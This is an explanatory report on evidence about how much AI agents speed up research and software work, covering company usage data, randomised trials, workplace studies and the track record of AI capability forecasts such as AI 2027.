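The second and fourth figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. An agent that watches a training run saves its owner a tedious job, but it doesn't shorten the run or improve the idea behind it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates in broader categories, which were 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for work on research infrastructure.

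OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, which could distort the figures in either direction. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If routine tasks are 80% of what researchers give it, its overall success rate is 52%. If researchers start to give it harder work and routine tasks fall to 40%, the rate drops to 36%, although the model hasn't changed. If they learn instead to stop giving it the tasks it usually fails, the rate rises. The measurement is also uncertain because, for the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes.

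Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. OpenAI's agents did about half an eight-hour workday of work per researcher each day in May, and 5.7 workdays by October. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and the tenth of researchers who used agents most each used at least $23,000.

Progress on tests has not sped up nearly as much. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch index, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index, and their periods overlap, so the comparison could hide a larger change. Research also takes time to reach a finished model, and most of the extra agent work is only a few months old.

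Another way to estimate the speed-up is to ask researchers how much they value their agents. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A researcher who would make the first trade believes that 60 people with agents get about as much done as 100 people without them, which is about 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, but the result is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the twelvefold gains Anthropic's staff reported. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at the two companies at about 1.6 times.

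People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea behind the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

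In the September report, very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while a program may take thousands of lines. Still, the finding is consistent with the interviews.

Computing power may be the next limit. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. If chips are already scarce, agents that write experiments faster will partly just add to the number waiting to run.

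### Code, automation and Google's figures

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and research systems in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of its share of the research. If people wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times that amount, Claude's share would be 80% whether or not the extra code was useful.

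The total amount of code is more informative. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), first author on METR's time-horizon paper, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else, eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research.

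Kwa assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reader wrote in the forum discussion of Kwa's post that their team can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. On that account, the eightfold increase consists largely of low-effort attempts that nobody would have thought worth making before. Researchers can still benefit from these attempts, but by much less than the volume of code suggests.

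Anthropic's R&D automation index is meant to measure how much responsibility Claude has for research, instead of the volume of work it produces. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended this trend and found that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and six months of data is a short record for predicting the next fifteen months. The last tasks AI takes over are also likely to be the hardest to automate, which would make the trend flatten before it reached 100%.

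Google published a chart of agents' success on its staff's tasks with Gemini 4 Argon in September. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend, but it allows a comparison with OpenAI.

### Minutes or hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five index points, he predicts that models with the same index scores would reach about six hours and nine hours on METR's tasks, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

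The human times explain much of the gap, because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If the companies' estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, dividing by those ratios leaves a gap of roughly twofold to sevenfold at OpenAI and twofold to eightfold at Google. Naam anticipates this and argues that the difference is too large to come from familiarity alone. He is probably right, but nobody has timed researchers on the companies' tasks, so the remaining gap could be larger or smaller.

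Company work is also messier than METR's tasks. Some requests are ambiguous or impossible, or fail because a tool breaks. These failures matter most at high success rates. If 15% of requests can't succeed whatever the model does, it must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a typical success curve, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a quarter of its length. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests, and although the size of the correction is a guess, he found that his conclusions barely changed.

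The choice of 80% also strongly affects the estimated growth rate. The table below shows a rough calculation from OpenAI's two published task lengths. It places each group of tasks at the middle of its range and fits METR's type of curve through the two points.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
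| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 25% | 2 hours 32 minutes | 11 hours 40 minutes | 3 months |

The same four percentages show either very slow progress or progress faster than METR's latest trend, depending on the reliability required. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the calculation implies that they hardly improved at completing short ones reliably. The figures for 80% reliability are the least certain, because they lie well outside the range of two to eight hours. Any error in either data point also carries directly into a two-point fit, and changes in delegation affect every row. Even so, Naam's finding of slow growth seems to apply to high reliability, not to the length of task that agents can sometimes complete.

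The gap in level is also smaller at a 50% success rate. If recent models succeed half the time on tasks in METR's new suite that take a person a working week, their benchmark horizon is about 18 times OpenAI's two-hour figure. That ratio is at the top of the range that familiarity with the project could explain.

As Naam accepts, exponential growth could close even a 33-fold gap fairly quickly. Closing it would take 18 months at METR's latest pace and two years at the 50% pace in the table, but almost eight years at the 80% pace.

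The success rate an agent needs to speed up research depends on how long people spend checking its work. Consider a task that would take a researcher three hours, where briefing an agent and checking its result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. With March's success rate of 23%, delegating takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time on average, which saves very little. With October's 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so the researcher gets through such tasks 1.4 times as fast. If briefing and checking took an hour, delegating would have taken more time than it saved in March, and would have saved only about 13% in October.

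## Experiments and workplace studies: does greater capability become greater output?

The companies' records show agents doing more work, but not how much the staff would have achieved without them. A randomised trial can estimate this for a particular group of people and tasks. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, so enthusiasts can't choose to be in the group that uses it. Workplace studies don't assign AI at random, but they cover far more people and can follow the work closer to a finished product.

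### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had, on average, worked for five years on projects with more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

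The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own gains from AI.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on work the developers knew well, where they needed the least help. Becker and colleagues expected AI to be more useful on new projects or unfamiliar code. The study had only 16 developers, too few to separate the possible causes of the slowdown.

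METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in working time. METR still thinks the true savings were probably larger, because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted.

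Some developers refused to join the trial because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. If AI shortens seven of a developer's ten equally long tasks by 4% and the other three by 80%, it saves about 27% of the total time. But if the developer withholds those three, the trial would measure a saving of only 4%.

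Agents also make working time harder to measure, because a developer can do something else while an agent runs. These problems will grow as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it.

An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have raised the average, but it also suggests that developers still expected too much of AI.

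### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

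Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. Nine successes are too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

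Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

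The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes about specific genetic sequences and materials, which beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk, because models and people's skill in using them will both improve.

### Persuasion

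AI has a clearer advantage when the job requires only text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

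The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

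The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a human debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The AI could therefore fit far more factual claims into a conversation, and participants mostly could not tell which were accurate.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

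Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and typically talked for 14 minutes, conditions that a real campaign could rarely count on.

### Unpublished research questions

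*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't find or remember the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

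They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing computing faults. Nine of the 11 collaborators who gave the researchers a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

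A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these. If most progress comes from improving performance on measurable targets, the agents' poor judgement matters less.

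Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave groups of agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science, without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Theoretical work may suit agents better, partly because a computer can check some proofs, but most of this output still lacks the kind of expert grading that Kirgis and colleagues arranged.

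### From more code to more software

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

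This comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to remove the effects of company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use.

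Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the cause of any gain in output remains uncertain. Someone with a busy month ahead might write more code and use AI more, even if AI didn't help. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet started give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

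The target could also have distorted the count. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces, but longer code isn't necessarily more valuable.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work closer to the point where it reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

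| Measure | Output compared with similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So commits rose by 180% while releases rose by 30%. Matching can't rule out that developers adopt AI just as they start an ambitious project. The researchers tried to limit this problem by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on tools that don't use AI. Their data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

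### What comes between capability and output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

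A is the amount of code developers produce with AI, and H is the human work of checking and releasing it. Both start at 1, and the exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. With H fixed, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited A raises it by only 26%. Doubling both doubles output.

**Review** was the clearest bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, so the number with a human comment grew only about 1.7-fold. The company therefore got some of its extra output by checking less closely. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which makes a sudden drop in quality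 unlikely, but this measure misses many defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

AI-written code may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Scientists also spend time checking AI's work. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the results.

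**Integration**, or making new work fit what already exists, is harder in old systems. He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by an estimated 12% in older ones, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. The result fits METR's first trial, in which AI struggled with large, mature projects and their unwritten rules.

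Demand can limit the value of finished software. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four online marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

In other cases, AI speeds up a task that wasn't limiting output. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could run many experiments but were bad at choosing ones that would answer the question.

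Companies can ease some of these constraints by hiring reviewers, redesigning work or letting AI do more of the checking. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues found that investment in computers between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only when companies also reorganised work and taught new skills. Current results may therefore understate what today's models could do in a company that had adapted to them.

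### Old results and new models

Experiments take so long that developers have often replaced the models by the time the results appear. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it six months later. By December 2026 its newest models were about 16 months old. If time horizons double every four months, current models can complete software tasks 16 times as long as those models could. Nobody knows how much that improvement would help a beginner in a laboratory, so the trial's null result doesn't show whether current models would help.

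In METR's first trial, developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI tools than without them. Developers who returned for the second trial, using tools from less than a year later, took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The uncertainty is large, but citing the first trial as evidence about current tools ignores the second.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, while a demonstrated capability remains. This rule is sensible for judging what models can do, but it works less well for judging what organisations gain from them. A better model won't give people more time to try new apps, and it may produce even more code for the same reviewers to check. An old failure also gives no reason to assume that a newer model would succeed.

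Repeating these tests on new models would help, and some are easier to repeat than others. Kirgis and colleagues need only unpublished papers and willing authors, and they plan to test newer models on a larger set. Repeating the biology trial would require about 150 people for eight weeks, and probably more people to give a clear answer.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the problem of withheld tasks. But that design would need more participants to reach the same precision, and some would have to give up AI completely.

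## Forecasts and how they turned out

Experiments lag behind the newest models, so anyone planning several years ahead has to rely on forecasts. People have made detailed predictions about large language models since 2020, and enough of the target dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics and later overestimated scores on a leading software test.

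### Ways of forecasting

The simplest method is to extend a past trend. Soon after GPT-3 came out, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* did this with OpenAI's results for eight models of different sizes on 11 categories of test, such as translation and reading comprehension. Finnveden rescaled each score so that 0% meant guessing and 100% meant a perfect result. On a test with four choices per question, where guessing gets 25%, a score of 60% becomes 47%. He plotted the rescaled scores against each model's loss and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate how much compute a lower loss would take.

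Most categories had improved in a nearly straight line, but scores can't go above 100%, so Finnveden also fitted S-curves, which level off. Suppose a rescaled score is 40% and rising by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The straight line and the S-curve both give about 70% after a thousandfold increase. After a millionfold increase, the line gives 100% and the S-curve 89%. Finnveden preferred the S-curve as a central guess but thought it more likely to be too low than too high. He didn't fit straight lines to arithmetic and unscrambling words because small models made no progress on them and larger ones improved very fast.

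In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, extended trends to describe a whole future model. He argued that people usually underestimate a fast-moving field because they take the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. His essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?* predicted a model with superhuman ability in programming, hacking and mathematics that would work about five times as fast as a person. He also expected its developer to have enough computing power for the model to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed. This figure is more plausible than it sounds, since the compute that trained GPT-3 could have produced as much text as a person could think through in about 3,400 years.

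Steinhardt guessed that the 2030 model could do the equivalent of several days of human work before someone had to correct it. In 2026, models reached the point of completing tasks that take people about a working week, on METR's newest set of software tasks. METR's figure is for success half the time, so the two measures differ, but his guess now looks too cautious.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, instead based his forecast on the growth of the inputs. He estimated that compute and better algorithms each contributed roughly a threefold gain per year, or about tenfold together. He also included a gain from turning chatbots into agents, which he couldn't measure as precisely. He argued that by 2027 these gains would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that models might plausibly do the job of an AI researcher.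 The input figures are fairly easy to check, but the conclusion also depends on what a second jump of that size would bring, and there has been only one earlier jump to learn from.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, also based her forecast on inputs in a 2020 draft report. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a model as capable as a person, and then when a developer could afford it. Finnveden explains that the estimate depends heavily on how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. For predicting text, one token is enough, and a person processes a token in about a quarter of a second. Learning how to learn a new skill might take days of experience, or about 100,000 times as much, and training would need proportionally more compute. Cotra's median date for AI that transforms the economy was about 2050, which she moved to about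 2040 in 2022.

Expert panels and prediction platforms collect people's judgements. A platform such as Metaculus publishes a question with a rule for settling it, lets anyone submit a forecast, and combines the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. People can allow for things that trend lines leave out, such as a new law or a war, but they can also all overlook the same thing.

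*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, a detailed description of one possible future. In it, AI agents take over AI research during 2027 and build systems far more capable than people. The scenario has two endings, one in which companies race on and one in which they slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, previously worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

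His co-author Eli Lifland explained in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims and each is 90% likely, the chance that all 20 are right is 12%. Grading a scenario claim by claim is fairer than asking whether the whole scenario happened.

The title also misled people about the date. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spread the rest over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

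### The record since 2021

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (AI experts) | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| Year of an Olympiad gold medal | 2023 | 2028 (Metaculus median) | 2025 |
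| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 2025 | 88% | 81% |

The predictions for 2022 come from a contest that Steinhardt organised. In 2021, the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected that score to nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold when Google trained a model on scientific and mathematical text. However, they overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the model.

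The forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. One surprise is weak evidence that the forecasts were poor, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But the institute later looked at four AI benchmarks from the tournament together and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected much slower progress. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

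A more recent panel also seems to have underestimated progress. Bengio and colleagues report that the institute's experts saw a 50% chance of AI scoring 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and the same chance of it scoring 75% by 2030. GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the hardest tier by September 2026 and would almost certainly score above 75% on the undergraduate-level problems, so the experts' 2030 forecast was probably about four years too late.

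The institute also asked how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median forecast was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR's central estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is about twofold, so the forecast remains open.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a 2025 survey whose respondents overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by seven points. Part of the gap may come from faulty test problems that rejected some correct repairs. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

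Short-term forecasts of a broad average, such as Ho and colleagues' one-year extension of their capability scores, have done better. A new training method that suddenly works for mathematics has less effect on an average over many benchmarks. But planners usually want to know when a model will be able to do a particular job, which is much harder to predict.

AI models aren't yet good at this kind of forecasting either. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But it was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. It also dated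 advances nine and a half months too late on average, which suggests that asking a model when the next breakthrough will come won't correct for human forecasters' caution.

### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and calculated a pace for each numerical prediction. If the scenario predicted that a quantity would double in six months and it took a year, the pace would be 50%. Overall, they found that progress had been about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%.

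The overall figure combines predictions that turned out very differently. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of 2025, which put that prediction behind schedule too.

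The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used, because the team published a graph with a mistake in it. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph. The first figure is more informative about the model, though the second is a fairer grade for what readers saw.

Most of the scenario's descriptions also held up. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and descriptions are easier to read generously than numbers.

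At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would come only about a year to a year and a half late. Those set in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication, would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. The end of the scenario's 2027 would fall in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

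Naam is much harsher. The team's forecast for a fast takeoff was that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months. Naam compares this with what agents do in daily work at OpenAI and Google, and finds it too high by a factor of more than 100. He accepts that the forecast referred to METR-style tasks, and that the team had warned that real work could be very different. His comparison is therefore a poor test of the team's benchmark prediction, though it does give companies good reason not to plan staffing from its chart.

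### Three years from a 40-hour task

A simple projection shows how quickly small disagreements grow. Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. METR's newest results put recent models at about a working week, and Naam quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 30 to 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it is:

horizon = 40 hours × 2^(t/T)

Three years at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is exactly ten doublings. This multiplies the horizon by 1,024 and gives about 41,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work. At the long-run doubling time of seven months there are only 5.1 doublings, and the result is about 1,400 hours, or some eight working months. The table adds other assumptions:

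| Assumption | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 41,000 hours (20 working years) |
| Doubles every 7 months | 1,400 hours (8 working months) |
| Starts at 3.6 months, and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 6,200 hours (3 working years) |
| Starts at 3.6 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | No finite answer |
| Doubles every 3.6 months for 18 months, then every 7.2 months | 7,200 hours (3.6 working years) |
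| OpenAI's own research tasks, 50% success | 330 hours (2 working months) |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, 80% success | 1 hour |

Uncertainty about the rate matters more the further ahead one looks. After one year, the two constant rates give horizons of about 400 and 130 hours, a threefold difference. After three years, the difference is 29-fold. The difference in dates is less dramatic. The horizon would reach 41,000 hours in three years at the faster rate and in a little under six at the slower one, and both would be too soon for a government that needs ten years to retrain its workforce.

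The **shape of the curve** could matter even more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 36 months. No model will complete infinitely long tasks, so the formula must have stopped being useful by then. Those who expect the trend to speed up argue that a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. But if long projects depend on judgement, and models learn it slowly, the doublings should take longer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this disagreement a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons. They also don't know what horizon would be long enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be.

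The projection also assumes that the inputs keep growing. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If customers don't pay enough to justify that spending, investors may stop funding it, and growth would then depend mostly on better algorithms. In the table, halving the pace midway cuts the result by more than 80%. But the inputs could also grow faster than before if AI systems speed up research.

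The last two rows test whether the measure tracks real work. They extrapolate from rough estimates for OpenAI's tasks between March and October, when the task length doubled every five months at 50% success but only every 19 months at 80%. Two data points can't support a serious three-year forecast, particularly at 80%. Still, a company that needs reliable agents could see modest progress in the same three years that the benchmark horizon grows a thousandfold.

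Nobody could check a 20-year horizon directly, because METR would first have to find people who had done a task that long. Long before horizons reached that length, forecasters would have to switch to a different measure, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research.

### Two reversals in a year

The AI Futures Project has already begun to do this, and has changed its forecasts sharply. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the original scenario, in large part because the project expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian, gives the new date for superintelligence as 2034. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, who worked on the International AI Safety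 Report. He thought many people were pushing their dates back because AI's performance was so uneven and the real world changes slowly.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

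In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates but added a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. They subtract one from the uplift, because engineers with no help from AI have an uplift of one, and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. An uplift of 1.2 would become 1.4 after one doubling, 1.8 after two and 2.6 after three. Uplift is closer to the question than task length is, but the method relies on estimates of it, and people have often misjudged their own.

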